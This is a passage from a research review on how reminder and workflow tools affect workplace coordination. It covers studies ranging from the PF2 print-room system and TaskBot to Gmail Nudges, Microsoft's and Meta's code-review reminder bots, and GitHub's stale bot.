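Most evidence on how The Coordinator worked in practice comes from its designers. Winograd reported that it and its successors worked much better for managing engineering changes in a large manufacturing division than for researchers in a telecommunications laboratory. He thought people welcomed the structure when it replaced a jumble of paper forms but resented it when it replaced ordinary email. According to Flores and colleagues, The Coordinator worked best where users were confident of their position and knew which requests they could safely refuse. Suchman found this odd for a product meant to bring order to confused offices.

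Suchman also cites field reports from 1986 and 1990 in which users used some of the program's features and ignored others as it suited them. If a group uses the request label only now and then, its list of open requests is a poor guide to what people have agreed to do. In a later answer to her critics, *Speech Acts and Voices* (1995), Suchman acknowledged that she had analyzed the designers' writings and had not studied the program in use. She added that she did not object to categories as such. She cared about who defined them, and she thought The Coordinator presented managers' concerns as everybody's.

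### How the printers kept work moving

*Workflow From Within and Without* (Bowers, Button and Sharrock, 1995) supplied the close observation that this debate lacked. It reports a study of a printing company it calls Establishment Printers. The company employed more than 2,000 people and had won contracts to run print rooms for a UK government organization, "the Department". The study covered three of these print rooms, two in the north of England and one in London.

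Office staff put each job in the in-tray of a suitable operator, with a copy of the order attached and the most urgent work usually on top. Operators often changed the sequence. A digital machine could print one job while its operator scanned the next, so operators looked through their trays for a long, simple run they could start before dealing with fiddly jobs. A long run also kept the machine busy over lunch, when one operator would start it and another would finish it.

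Operators also "jumped the gun" by starting work before it had officially reached them. For example, they might print the covers of a monthly report before its contents arrived. When a customer phoned for more copies of a stored document, the office wrote a memo and usually processed it the next morning. Operators would stop by the administrators' desks to see what had come in, and sometimes printed the copies straight away. The administrators knew about this and cooperated.

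Much of the help they gave each other needed no discussion. Operators could see their colleagues across the room and could hear from a machine's pitch when it was about to run out of paper, so whoever was nearby could refill it. At one northern site, a large window separated the shopfloor from the counter where Mary served walk-in customers. Office staff gave her simple jobs that she could put down whenever somebody came in. Operators with too much to do could sometimes pass work to her just by glancing over and getting a nod. Like the ambulance dispatchers who helped a busy neighbor, Mary could see when help was needed and could decline to give it.

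### What the system could record

PF2, the researchers' name for the workflow system, had keypads around the shopfloor. The office first had to register a job and give it a number. An operator then entered her identity and the job number when she started a process, such as copying or binding. When she finished, she entered both again, along with the materials she had used or wasted. The software assumed that the processes followed one another, that one operator carried out each, and that nobody did two at once, but the printers' usual methods broke all three assumptions.

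| What the printers did | The obstacle in PF2 | What the record would show |
|---|---|---|
| Printed an urgent job early | The job had no number yet | No work on the job |
| Scanned one job while printing another | The operator was already logged on to the printing | Printing but no scanning, though the company wanted to charge for both |
| Split a big job among three people | Each process had one operator | One person working and two apparently idle |
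| Took over a machine at lunchtime | The second operator had to log on as the first | A first operator who never took lunch |

Logging also took time. A job with unusual materials could take several minutes to enter, and an operator might handle dozens of jobs a day. Entering a run of 20,000 copies took about as long as entering a run of two, so the system was most burdensome for small jobs. Customers at the counter had to wait while staff typed.

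The system also made people warier of helping each other. *Disempowerment and Resistance in the Print Industry?*, by Button, Mason and Sharrock, describes what is evidently the same system under another invented name. Operators had to answer for any wasted paper and repeated jams recorded under their identity numbers. An operator who cleared a jam for an absent colleague had to log the work, and logging it under the colleague's number could leave the colleague with the blame if something went wrong. This brought doubt and mistrust into exchanges that had once needed little more than a nod.

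The London site kept using the keypads and made do with features meant for special cases. Operators could enter some work afterwards as a "labour charge". They could also log several jobs together as a "gang", but PF2 then divided the time and materials equally among them. A job of two copies would appear to have used as much paper as a job of 200, and a job printed entirely on white paper might appear to have used 0.09 sheets of blue. Staff therefore used this option only for nearly identical jobs.

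London staff worked overtime every week after the contract began. In six months they emptied their in-trays during the working day only once, after PF2 had been out of order for three days. The study does not separate the system's effect from that of the workload, but the timing suggests that logging was a considerable part of the problem.

The northern sites found a simpler solution. The office still registered jobs each morning, but operators ignored the keypads and wrote the details on the paper forms that came with the jobs. An administrator typed everything into PF2 at the end of the day or the start of the next.

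### Why the company kept it

The company could not drop PF2, because its contract with the Department required a system that captured data from the shopfloor in real time. The Department inspected the reports at monthly meetings to check that it was getting the service it paid for. PF2 was also supposed to provide up-to-date stock figures and a live view of all three sites. The northern sites gave up these benefits when they began logging late, but they could still produce the reports.

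The Department would not accept the operators' handwritten notes as an objective account, because the operators were describing their own work. It accepted PF2's reports, although an administrator had entered the same notes into the system. Button and colleagues say the staff saw this as a realistic way to keep production going and did not mean to fool the Department, which seemed satisfied with the service. The totals may well have been accurate, but the Department had asked for data captured as the work happened and was getting a reconstruction made hours later.

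Its wish for a record was still reasonable. Officials who never saw the print room could not judge whether a bill was fair from glances and machine noises. A manager of several sites, or someone who had joined the week before, would have had much the same difficulty. Bowers and colleagues accept that a system like PF2 could be sensible if a company includes the cost of the extra work in its bid and customers do not demand more than is practical. The paper forms were explicit records too, but they caused far less trouble because they accompanied the job and operators could fill them in when convenient.

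### Whether the workers were resisting

PF2 recorded how long operators spent at their machines and how much paper they wasted, so Button and colleagues considered whether the unused keypads were a protest against surveillance. Their observations didn't fit the argument of some sociologists that electronic monitoring was making resistance harder, or the argument of others that workers still found plenty of ways to resist.

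The operators complained that PF2's way of logging interfered with printing. They were not hiding the information it would have collected, since they went on recording their times, waste and machine stoppages on paper. Their local managers, former operators who helped work out the new routine, already knew from being in the room who worked well. The operators were also enthusiastic about the digital printing machines, which they used every day.

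Button and colleagues studied one company, whose skilled staff cooperated closely with their managers, and they do not claim that workers elsewhere never resist. The trouble over identity numbers shows that operators did mind individual tracking when it could lead to the wrong person being blamed. The case also complicates Suchman's concern about managers' categories, because an outside customer had demanded the record and the local managers worked around the system alongside their staff.

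### What a gap in the record can mean

Operators at a northern site worked first and logged later. In the middle of an afternoon, PF2 would have listed the jobs the office had registered that morning and shown no work on any of them, though the operators might already have printed half. Software that prompted operators about every job without a recorded start would have interrupted them throughout the room over work that was under way or finished.

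The same gap would have been more informative by the following afternoon, because an administrator had normally entered the previous day's work by then. Anyone who knew this routine could have chosen a sensible time for a reminder. PF2's data alone would not have been enough, because a job that nobody had started looked the same as one whose paperwork was still in its plastic jacket. The system could also show an operator as working when they were at lunch.

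Neither print study counted how often a gap hid finished work. Much of today's office software records edits and messages automatically, so people have less to log late. But a chat-based task bot that relies on people to mark their tasks as done can still flag a finished task as neglected, and automatic records leave out anything done outside the software. If Ruth had spent her three days on the phone with the cleaning contractor, the channel would have looked just as quiet.

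## Reminder tools in office teams

The printers had to log their work by hand because PF2 had no other way to detect it. Office software has more information to use, since people put many of their requests and promises in emails and chats. Around 2018, tools began using these messages to remind people of things they might have forgotten. TaskBot, a prototype by researchers at Microsoft and West Virginia University, followed up on a task when somebody asked it to. Microsoft's Viva Daily Briefing searched people's messages for promises and requests and listed them in a morning email. Gmail started marking messages that had gone unanswered for a few days.

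TaskBot was an experiment, Microsoft stopped sending the briefing in 2023, and Gmail now has a newer AI Inbox as well as its prompts. These earlier tools differ in who starts a reminder and who sees it, and those differences matter just as much for the agents that followed.

### How TaskBot followed a task

Toxtli, Monroy-Hernández and Cranshaw (2018), in *Understanding Chatbot-mediated Task Management*, give an example in which Alice mentions TaskBot in the team's chat and asks it to remind Bob to submit a proposal. TaskBot acknowledges the request, then passes it on to Bob in a private chat and asks when he can have it done. Bob answers "tomorrow". The next day TaskBot asks if he has finished and, if not, when he expects to. Once he replies that he is done, TaskBot marks the task as complete and tells Alice.

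Bob could also reject the task. If Alice mentioned several people, TaskBot gave the task to all of them. The designers had tried having it ask possible assignees one at a time, but dropped the idea. They left it to users to call on the bot because they thought software could not yet reliably tell from a conversation what people intended to do about a task.

An earlier version of TaskBot checked on every task each morning and afternoon. People in the pilot tests found this too frequent and annoying, so the researchers made the bot follow up at the time each person had given. The earlier version would ask Bob about the proposal in the morning even if he had planned to write it that night. After the change, TaskBot sent fewer messages, and Bob had effectively agreed to the question when he gave a date.

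### A week in eight teams

The researchers gave TaskBot to eight teams on Microsoft's Redmond campus for one working week. Each team had two to five members, and 19 people took part in total. The teams created 88 tasks and marked 65 as complete. The other 23 may have been unfinished, canceled, or finished without anyone telling the bot.

Users received an average of 16 reminders each. That is about three per working day, or between three and four for every task. Eleven people answered a survey at the end:

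- Ten thought it important that the bot could remind other people.
- Nine thought it important that it tracked progress.
- Eight said they would use it in future.
- Six felt more productive.
- Four found it annoying.

Even with the new timing, some people complained about how often the reminders came. One person said they came at random times and interrupted focused work. An answer like "tomorrow" doesn't specify an hour, so the bot could remind Bob on the day he chose and still interrupt him at a bad time. The survey results also fit Dourish and Bellotti's objection that the person who does the reporting is often not the one who benefits. Nearly everyone liked being able to remind others, and the complaints came from people who received the reminders.

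The study is too small and short to show that TaskBot helped teams get more work done. It had no comparison group, and the researchers asked each participant to create at least three tasks. If everyone did so, 57 of the 88 tasks went toward meeting that minimum. The teams also shared a workplace and talked face to face, so they could find out why something was late without TaskBot. The number of participants is also a little uncertain, since the figure of 57 assumes 19 people but the team sizes listed in the paper add up to 22.

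### Reminding the boss

Five of the teams consisted of a manager and one or more subordinates. Subordinates gave tasks to managers about as often as managers gave tasks to them (35 percent of all tasks versus 31 percent), and the rest were between peers. But 83 percent of the tasks from subordinates to managers were reminders about something already pending, compared with 47 percent of the tasks from managers to subordinates.

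The most likely explanation is that managers have the authority to assign new work, while subordinates can usually only ask about work their manager has already agreed to do. TaskBot may also have made asking easier. An employee who needs her boss's signature can ask once and have the bot repeat the question, instead of waiting or pestering him herself. The study cannot show whether subordinates reminded their managers more often as a result, because nobody counted the reminders they gave in person. Toxtli and colleagues call this evidence preliminary and do not give the numbers behind the two percentages.

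Unlike many people, TaskBot made no allowance for a manager's rank when a reply was late. But it let the manager choose the date and sent its question privately. If Tom had used it, Ruth could have answered "in two weeks" without the rest of the channel seeing, though everyone could still have read Tom's original request, which named her.

### Dates that people leave vague

Ruth might have preferred to give no exact date. Twenty-nine percent of the dates and times that people mentioned to TaskBot were ambiguous, and 60 percent of users gave at least one ambiguous date or time. One wrote "before tomorrow morning", which could mean this evening or six in the morning.

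In *Managing Uncertainty in Time Expressions for Virtual Assistants*, Rong, Brewer and colleagues (2017) point out that people often use imprecise time expressions because they are unsure of the time. Software that converts these into exact times can get them wrong. For example, someone who asks for a work reminder "this afternoon" may get it at noon, while out at lunch.

Toxtli and colleagues, who cite this research, add that people are sometimes ambiguous on purpose. They conclude that bots need ways to resolve some of the ambiguity. This makes sense when someone forgot to mention an hour, but it could undermine someone who was being vague deliberately. Suppose a designer says she will look at a colleague's logo "sometime next week" because she hopes he will lose interest in it. If the bot asks which day, she has to commit or refuse, both of which she was trying to avoid. The bot could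 instead accept "next week" and wait until the end of that week before following up.

The researchers counted ambiguous dates but did not establish why people used them, so the 29 percent does not measure how often people were avoiding a commitment. Many may just have been writing the way people normally talk.

### Promises found in the mail

People had to give TaskBot its tasks, but the Viva Daily Briefing looked for tasks on its own. Outlook users received the briefing every morning between 2020 and 2023. It used machine learning to search their emails and Teams messages for commitments (things they had said they would do), requests (things others had asked them to do) and follow-ups (things they had asked of others). Users could mark an item as done or choose a reminder date, which added the item to their to-do list.

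*AI-Powered Reminders for Collaborative Tasks* (Morrison, Iqbal and Horvitz, 2024) gives an example from Horvitz's inbox. A conference organizer had invited him to submit some research, and he had replied that he would think about it. He didn't write this down, and the deadline was approaching when the briefing reminded him. He submitted a paper, which won an award. The briefing found the thread because it searched for what he had said he would do. A tool that looked only for missing replies would have missed it, because Horvitz had replied.

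The researchers interviewed 11 Microsoft employees, who went through their old briefings and described what each task was and whether they had dealt with it. They then surveyed 45 more. The comments in the survey lined up closely with how people rated the tool, although some people made more than one of them:

| Comment on the briefing | People who made it | Of these, found it valuable | Did not |
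|---|---|---|---|
| It reminded them of things they had forgotten, or gave a useful extra reminder | 16 | 15 | 1 |
| It was inaccurate or out of date | 12 | 3 | 9 |
| It told them about things they already knew or had dealt with | 9 | 1 | 8 |

One person complained that the briefing listed tasks they had already completed or were tracking elsewhere. A finished task could appear there for much the same reason that a printed job could look untouched in PF2. In another person's team, people usually solved problems by calling each other, which left little in writing for the software to find.

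The briefing also tended to remind people of the wrong tasks. Its designers had set it to prioritize items likely to be urgent, but the things people said they forgot were mostly minor. Eleven mentioned tasks or meetings of low urgency or importance, ten mentioned ad hoc requests and meetings, and eight mentioned small jobs such as sending somebody a link. People are more likely to remember important tasks or write them down, so a reminder about one is more likely to be redundant. Morrison and colleagues suggest that designers reconsider this priority. By their reasoning, an article Ruth had promised to send Tom would have been a better subject for a reminder than her decision about the cleaning contractor.

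One frequent user had started putting action items in the body of emails so the briefing would catch them. The Coordinator had required people to label their requests so the software could process them, and this person was doing something similar by choice. This habit probably made the list more complete, and perhaps the emails clearer. It also meant that the briefing worked better for people willing to write with it in mind.

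It is harder to say which work styles benefited. People who valued the briefing more also tended to use it more. Those who used it more tended to discuss tasks by email, turn emails into tasks, have fewer scheduled meetings and delegate less. These findings are only suggestive, because they come from a statistical model with ten measures and 45 people, who described their own habits. Neither having a clean inbox nor having many projects had a significant effect in the paper's models, and the estimates for many projects were slightly positive, so the models do not support the paper's concluding suggestion that people with clean inboxes and many projects may benefit less.

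The study didn't measure whether colleagues got answers sooner or teams missed fewer deadlines. All the participants and two of the three authors worked for the company that made the briefing, and only one interviewee was a manager. The study is reasonable evidence that private reminders can help people with small, forgotten tasks, but much weaker evidence about whether they help a team.

### Gmail and the three-day prompt

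Google added prompts called Nudges to Gmail in 2018. They return a message to the top of the inbox with an orange note that reads "Received 3 days ago. Reply?" or "Sent 5 days ago. Follow up?" (9to5Google). According to Google's *Gmail will now remind you to respond* (2018), the feature is on by default, but users can turn it off.

Gmail marks only some old messages. *6 Gmail AI features to help save you time* (Fernández de Lara, 2023) explains that a machine learning model finds unanswered incoming emails and predicts which of them the user would normally answer. For sent mail, Gmail can suggest a follow-up after more than three days without a response. *5 ways the new Gmail can help you get more done* (Izatt, 2018) mentions frequent contacts as one of the cues Gmail uses to pick out higher-priority messages.

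Gmail can reasonably predict from all this that a reply would be normal, but it may have no way to detect whether one is still needed. Two colleagues may have settled the question over lunch, or the sender may know that the answer depends on a meeting next month. A habit of prompt replies could even make the prediction worse. If Ruth usually answered Tom within a day, the model would be more likely to treat three days of silence as an oversight, whereas Tom might take it as a sign that this matter was different.

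There is little evidence of how well the prompts work. Before the launch, Google estimated that they would lead 8 percent of business users each week to remember to follow up on something important, according to Reuters' *Google aims to lure Microsoft Outlook users with biggest Gmail redesign*. This was the company's own forecast, and it didn't account for the downsides of unnecessary prompts, including follow-ups that annoyed their recipients.

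Early reactions to Gmail's prompts suggest what some of those drawbacks might be. Trusted Reviews complained that many prompts concerned conversations that had ended naturally, or replies that the sender was happy to wait for. Jacob Bank, who led the Gmail product team, had said that the prompts were infrequent and could save people from serious mistakes. A Vice writer (2018) quoted him and expected to find the prompts useful, but objected to software that shamed people into answering. Slate similarly described guilt that came from one's own inbox. These are a few journalists' opinions, so they don't show how common the problem was, but they do suggest that a prompt can feel like a reproach even when nobody else sees it.

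### Who sees the reminder

If Tom had emailed his proposal to Ruth, Gmail might have prompted her to reply after three days and prompted him to follow up. Those prompts would have been based on much the same information as the agent's post in the channel. But Ruth could have ignored hers without explaining anything, and so could Tom, who already knew why she was waiting.

| Reminder | Who starts it | Who sees it | Whose name it carries |
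|---|---|---|---|
| Request to TaskBot | A colleague | Everyone in the channel | The colleague's |
| TaskBot's later check | The bot, at the time the person named | The person with the task | The bot's |
| Viva Daily Briefing | Software that searches messages | The user | Microsoft Viva's |
| Gmail prompt | Software that looks for missing replies | The user | Nobody's |
| Email sent because of a Gmail prompt | The user | The recipient | The user's |
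| The agent's post about Ruth | The agent | Everyone in the channel | The agent's |

The briefing and Gmail's prompts leave most coordination functions intact, because colleagues see the same silence as before. An accountant can still hold back a rough forecast, and a manager can still leave a hiring decision open. Signals about priority are easier to disturb. If a team leader answered every email as soon as Gmail prompted her, her team could no longer tell from her timing that the product launch mattered more than the summer party. An overloaded analyst's silence can also signal a need for help, but if the analyst answered a prompt with a quick "I'll get back to you", colleagues might not come over to see what was wrong.

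TaskBot has more mixed effects. Bob can keep unfinished work private because he discusses his progress only with the bot, and he can set his own pace. He can also leave a decision open if he can name a date for it. It is harder for him to decline without saying no, because the bot keeps reminding him until he finishes the task or rejects it. The bot also does little to show that he has taken on the task. In the published example, it tells Alice when Bob has finished but not that he has promised the proposal for tomorrow. Telling her that date would save her from wondering, though it might make Bob more careful about what he promises.

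A private reminder can affect other people if the user acts on it. Suppose Gmail prompts Tom to follow up with Ruth, and he writes, "Just checking on this." The email doesn't mention the prompt, so Ruth may conclude that he is getting impatient, especially if it arrives in the evening, as the experiments by Giurge and Bohns suggest. Tom may have sent it only because he saw Gmail's orange reminder text. None of these studies looked at how recipients interpreted such messages.

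Private reminders also have a drawback when someone really has forgotten. If Ruth overlooked the prompt as well as the proposal, neither Tom nor a colleague who could have helped would know there was a problem. Public reminders, such as automated prompts on overdue code reviews, can reach someone else who can act. But they need to be right more often, because an unnecessary public reminder may oblige the person to explain the delay to everybody, while an unnecessary private one usually just takes a moment of their attention.

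### From reminding to acting

Microsoft announced that it was pausing the briefing from January 15, 2023, to improve it. It directed people to Viva Insights, an add-in for Outlook and Teams, for features such as reviewing outstanding tasks. In a later notice to administrators, *Viva Insights* (2024), Microsoft announced that the add-in would stop suggesting tasks based on commitments and requests in messages. Morrison and colleagues found similar reminders in another product, the Microsoft 365 Feed.

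The idea has since returned in Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant. Touil (2026), in *Microsoft Today*, describes a preview of a Copilot briefing in Outlook that draws on email, calendars and chats to pick out priorities. Using a wider range of sources could help it avoid some of the old mistakes. For example, a chat might show that somebody has already answered an email.

Google has kept its older prompts while building something more ambitious. A Stony Brook University help page, *Turning On/Off AI Features (Nudges, Smart Reply, Smart Compose) in Google Mail*, still explained how to switch Nudges off when it was updated in November 2025. Google announced AI Inbox in January 2026 (Munis, 2026, *Google takes first steps toward an AI product*). By October it was reaching business users in the US (Mehta, 2026, *More Gmail users can now use Gemini to skim through work emails*). It brings up important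 emails and lists things to do. Gangwar (2026), in *Google could soon let Gemini handle your Gmail inbox for you*, found signs that Google was also working on a way for users to hand these tasks to Gemini, its AI model. Gemini would wait for a person to confirm before it sent any email or marked a task as complete.

That confirmation would give Tom a chance to stop an unwise follow-up before Ruth saw it. Other new tools have more freedom to act. In June 2026 Microsoft launched Scout, an agent that stays active in the background across Teams, Outlook and other programs. Mitchell (2026), in *Microsoft launches Scout personal agent for 365 work*, reports that it can schedule meetings, flag delays and act on a user's behalf under its own identity, within the permissions that users and their employers set. Microsoft calls such agents Autopilots. In November, Spataro (2026), in *Copilot at Microsoft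 Ignite*, announced an Autopilot feature for Copilot. It required early access, an extra license or both, according to Office Watch's *Microsoft Ignite 2026* (2026).

When an agent has its own identity, people can more easily see that software wrote a message, but not necessarily whether a person wanted it sent. If Tom's agent asked Ruth about the contractor, she would need to know whether Tom had told it to ask, had allowed it to follow up on anything overdue, or did not know it had written to her. With TaskBot, she could have found his request in the channel.

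## Automated prompts on overdue reviews and inactive issues

Gmail can only infer whether an email still needs a reply. Software teams' tools have more information, because the teams record who has to approve a piece of work and whether that person has done so. A programmer who wants to change a shared program submits a pull request, a proposal to add the change to the main version. In code review, colleagues read the proposal, ask for corrections, and approve or reject it. Someone then merges the approved pull request, which makes the change part of the program. People report bugs and ask for new features in separate threads called issues.

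Pull requests and issues often become inactive. In 2017, GitHub released a bot that labels inactive threads as stale and later closes them. Microsoft and Meta instead built systems that remind someone to act. The reminders shortened reviews in two large experiments, but closing threads has had more mixed results.

### How Microsoft's Nudge picks the moment and the person

*Nudge* (Maddila, Upadrasta and colleagues, 2020) describes a Microsoft system that sends reminders about overdue pull requests. The system first predicts how long each pull request should take, using a machine learning model trained on up to two years of earlier ones. Pull requests tended to take longer when the author submitted them late in the week, when they had many reviewers, or when the author's previous ones had been slow. Bug fixes and changes by long-serving staff tended to go through faster.

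When a pull request passes its predicted time, Nudge checks whether anyone has added code, commented or changed its status in the last 24 hours. If so, it waits. If not, it works out who has to act next:

- the author, if a reviewer's comments still need an answer, or if the reviewers have approved the change and nobody has merged it
- the reviewers, if they have not started, or if the author has dealt with all their comments.

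Nudge then mentions this person by name in a comment on the pull request, which also triggers an email. It sends at most one reminder per pull request.

The researchers had studied 200 unfinished pull requests that were at least two weeks old and found 130 waiting for the author and 70 waiting for reviewers. In 49 cases the reviewers had approved the change but the author was not ready to merge it. Nudge reminds these authors too, although some of them may be delaying the merge on purpose.

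### What happened to 12,356 overdue pull requests

Microsoft tried Nudge on 147 repositories (collections of code) over nine months. Nudge flagged 12,356 pull requests as overdue, and the researchers randomly chose what to do about each one.

| Treatment | Pull requests | Average time from opening to closing | Positive share of responses to the reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reminder | 3,856 | 197.2 hours | – |
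| Reminder based only on predicted time | 4,117 | 112.6 hours | 47 percent |
| Reminder that also took account of recent activity and who had to act | 4,383 | 77.7 hours | 78 percent |

Reminders based on timing alone made pull requests close much sooner, but most people who responded to them marked them as unhelpful. One pull request author objected that the reviewer was holding up the work, and another had dealt with the comments only the day before. Of 119 rejected reminders from an early version, 86 concerned pull requests with recent activity. Adding checks for recent activity and for who was holding up the work made the reminders more effective and more welcome. The predictions of how long a pull request would take were wrong by an average of 32.6 hours, only slightly better than the 36.4 hours from assuming that every pull request would take the average time.

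The trial may overstate the benefit to Microsoft as a whole. A reviewer could have several pull requests waiting, some with reminders and some without. Maddila and colleagues acknowledge that acting on a reminder means putting off other work. If that work included pull requests in the group without reminders, the gap between the groups would exceed the real gain. Closing a pull request doesn't always mean finishing it. One developer abandoned a change within a day of a reminder, which the researchers count as a benefit because it tidied the list. They did not test whether reviews became less careful.

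Even the full system sent some unhelpful reminders. One person was on vacation, and another was waiting for a different pull request to be merged first. Another replied, "I know what I am doing. This is not helpful." Nudge could account for weekends and popular public holidays, but not for personal leave or for pull requests that depended on each other. Microsoft still considered the results good enough to extend Nudge to 8,000 repositories. In 2021, Nudge sent 210,000 reminders in those repositories, and 71.5 percent got a positive response. This rollout had no comparison group, so it can't show how much time the reminders saved.

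### Meta's experiment with 31,000 developers

*Using Nudges to Accelerate Code Reviews at Scale* (2022) reports a survey in which 84.7 percent of Meta's developers were satisfied with the time their diffs (proposed code changes) spent in review. Satisfaction depended closely on how long a developer's slowest reviews took, so Meta concentrated on those. The paper describes Meta's NudgeBot, which reminds reviewers when nobody has acted on a diff for at least 24 hours.

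Meta used a fixed threshold because it could not predict review times. In *Understanding Why We Cannot Model How Long a Code Review Will Take*, Chen, Rigby and Nagappan (2022) found that once they excluded weekends, neither the size of a diff nor the number of meetings its reviewers had helped much with prediction. They suggested sending reminders near the start of the workday, and sooner on Fridays so that diffs did not wait all weekend. Microsoft's predictions were only slightly better than a simple average, which also suggests that review times are hard to predict. If colleagues already expect a review within about a day, a tool may not need a separate forecast for each change.

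NudgeBot also picks reviewers differently, by estimating who is most likely to act. According to DX's *Accelerating Code Reviews With Nudges*, a newsletter's summary of the research, one of the best predictors was how much time a reviewer had spent on the same author's work. This should get quick results, but it might send more work to people who already respond reliably. The reminder arrives as a chat message, and reviewers could choose "Remind Me Later" (Meta, 2022), which let them put off a review without explaining themselves on the diff.

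Fifteen teams volunteered to try the bot first. Meta then let people opt out, reworded the messages and grouped reminders to interrupt people less. The main experiment lasted 28 days, with about 15,000 developers in the group with reminders and 16,000 in the group without. Meta tried to keep people who often reviewed each other's diffs in the same group, which reduced the risk that reminders would speed up one group's work by delaying the other's.

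With NudgeBot:

- the average time that diffs spent waiting for review fell by 6.8 percent
- the average time to a reviewer's first action fell by 9.9 percent
- the share of diffs that took more than three days fell by about 12 percent.

The evidence is strongest for the drop in very long reviews and weakest for the drop in average waiting time, which only just reached statistical significance. Meta also worried that reviewers would approve changes without reading them properly, so it measured how long they spent looking at each diff and found no significant change. This is somewhat reassuring, but viewing time can't show whether reviewers caught as many bugs.

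Microsoft's 61 percent reduction and Meta's 7 percent are not comparable. Microsoft averaged only pull requests that were already overdue, while Meta averaged all diffs, most of which reviewers finished too quickly to trigger a reminder.

### Bots that close what has gone quiet

By default, GitHub's stale bot labels an issue or pull request as stale after 60 days without activity, and can post a warning. Any update removes the label, but if nothing happens for another seven days, the bot closes the thread. Probot, the project behind the original bot, archived it in 2023 and directs users to GitHub's replacement, which has the same 60-day default.

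Wessel, Steinmacher and colleagues, in *Should I Stale or Should I Close?*, examined how 765 open-source projects had set up the original bot. Of the projects with separate settings for issues, 67.6 percent exempted bug reports from the bot, which makes sense because a bug does not go away when people stop discussing it. Another 77 projects, about one in ten of those studied, had stopped the bot from closing anything.

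Pull requests waiting for a maintainer had less protection. Of the projects with separate settings for pull requests, 59 (58.4 percent) exempted those labeled as needing review. The same number exempted those on hold and those waiting for a license agreement, so many of these projects may have copied one file. Among the much larger group that used the same settings for issues and pull requests, about 3 percent exempted threads that needed review. So in most projects, contributors waiting for a maintainer could get the same warning as those who had lost interest.

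*Understanding the Helpfulness of Stale Bot for Pull-based Development* (Khatoonabadi, Costa and colleagues, 2023) followed 20 large projects for a year before and a year after they adopted the bot. The study estimated what would have happened if the earlier trends had continued and compared this with what did happen.

| Measure | Difference from the earlier trend |
|---|---|
| Pull requests closed without merging, first month | 15 percent more |
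| Pull requests closed without merging, whole year | 10 percent fewer |
| Pull requests merged, whole year | 24 percent fewer |
| Time to first review, for pull requests that were merged | 21 percent shorter |
| Active contributors each month | 14 percent fewer |

The bot appears to have cleared a backlog quickly and perhaps helped maintainers focus on the most promising work. The drop in contributors is a serious harm if the bot caused it, although their number was still growing, only more slowly than before. Khatoonabadi and colleagues had no comparison group of projects without the bot, and they accept that other changes could explain some of the results. Maintainers may also be more likely to install such a bot when they are struggling to keep up, in which case growth in contributors might have slowed without it.

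How often the bot stepped in depended more on its settings than on the size of the backlog. The blockchain project Solana had 27 open pull requests when it adopted the bot, and set the bot to label them after 15 days. The bot closed an average of 30.5 percent of the project's open pull requests each month. The software collection Nixpkgs had 2,054 open pull requests, but it set the bot to label them after 180 days and did not let it close any.

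### When the contributor is waiting for the maintainer

Suppose Priya fixes a bug in an open-source program in her spare time. She makes the corrections a reviewer asked for and hears nothing more. Sixty days later, the bot labels her pull request inactive and sends her a warning, though she has no changes left to make. She can write "still waiting for a review", which removes the label and restarts the inactivity timer, but a maintainer still has to read her work. If she takes the warning as a rejection and doesn't answer, the bot closes the pull request.

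Several findings suggest that this happens often. Khatoonabadi and colleagues compared pull requests the bot had acted on with those it left alone. In 19 of the 20 projects, the ones it acted on had waited longer between responses. In 14 projects, their authors had added more commits (saved sets of changes) after submitting them. In all 20, they came from people with fewer earlier pull requests, who may not know whether a long wait is normal.

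*On Wasted Contributions* (2021) studied pull requests that their contributors had abandoned. Almost half of these contributors had trouble dealing with maintainers' comments, so slow maintainers were not always the problem. But in 22.6 percent of cases the contributor had not received a timely review, in 9.3 percent a maintainer had not answered a question, and in 6.5 percent nobody had merged an approved change.

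In *Why Do Pull Requests Go Silent?*, Rahman, Akter and colleagues (2026) collected 14,234 pull requests that the bot had marked as stale in 19 of the same 20 projects. They read a sample of 1,500 general discussions to work out why each had stalled. In about 28 percent, the reviewer had not replied, had not given usable feedback or was away. In about 16 percent, the author had not replied or was away. In another 18 percent, the two had no real exchange. In one case, the reviewer had written that they were on holiday and would return to the work the following week.

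Only 39.56 percent of contributors with a stalled pull request submitted another one to the same project. This suggests that a maintainer who lets a bot close a newcomer's work may not get another chance to review it, though it does not prove that stalling drove the rest away, because many people contribute to a project only once. In the blog post *GitHub stale bot considered harmful*, DeVault (2021), a developer who worked for a competitor of GitHub, suggested that maintainers who install the bot may be ashamed of their unanswered issues and misunderstand what they owe contributors.

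### Noise from well-meant bots

A bot's comments can also disturb people who aren't involved in the overdue work. In *Don't Disturb Me*, Wessel et al. (2021) interviewed 21 developers with experience of bots on GitHub, and 12 described bots as a source of noise. One developer said that a friendly bot comment was no trouble if it appeared within a second or two, while they were still looking at the page, but that if it came three minutes later, they had to go back to see whether a person had asked them something.

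Stale bots could be particularly disruptive when maintainers first installed them, because they commented on every inactive pull request at once. They could do the same after recovering from a fault. SaltStack's maintainers avoided a burst of comments like this by shortening the waiting period before the bot commented in dozens of small steps during 2017.

Some developers missed their colleagues' comments among those from bots. Others stopped watching a project to escape the notifications, which would also have made them less aware of what their colleagues were doing. People differ in what they consider noise. The interviewees thought that a long automated explanation might annoy an experienced maintainer but help a newcomer, though one worried that it would put newcomers off too.

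### When inactivity is a good cue

Inactivity was a useful cue for reminders at Microsoft and Meta because the review process already defined the next step, such as reviewing or merging a change, and the system listed the people who could take it. Colleagues also had a rough idea of how long that step should take, and recipients could ignore or postpone a mistaken reminder.

Code review also avoids the main weakness of PF2, which was that printers could finish a job without touching a keypad. Every diff at Meta needs a review before it can go into the code, so if no approval appears in the system, the review is not finished, although there may still be a good reason for the delay.

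| Quiet matter | Next step | Who has to act | Usual time | Cost of a mistaken prompt or closure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overdue diff at Meta | Review it | The listed reviewers | About a day | The reviewer postpones a message |
| Priya's pull request | Review it | A maintainer, but the bot doesn't check | Varies by project | The project may lose her |
| An old bug report | Often undecided | Often nobody | None | A real bug disappears from the open list |
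| Tom's proposal to Ruth | Wait for the contractor's price | Ruth | None | Ruth has to explain herself to the channel |

An action that is easy to undo in the software can have effects on people that are hard to undo. A maintainer can usually reopen Priya's pull request with a click, but that won't help if she has moved on. Rahman and colleagues recommend that projects make clear who has to act next, and that stale bots take account of why a pull request has stalled. Nudge had done something similar years earlier, within one company.

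### AI agents as authors, reviewers and triagers

The best evidence on reminders dates from 2020 to 2022, when people wrote most of the code. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (Selvanayagam and Ghaleb, 2026) describes how AI agents now open and review pull requests, sometimes doing both on the same one.

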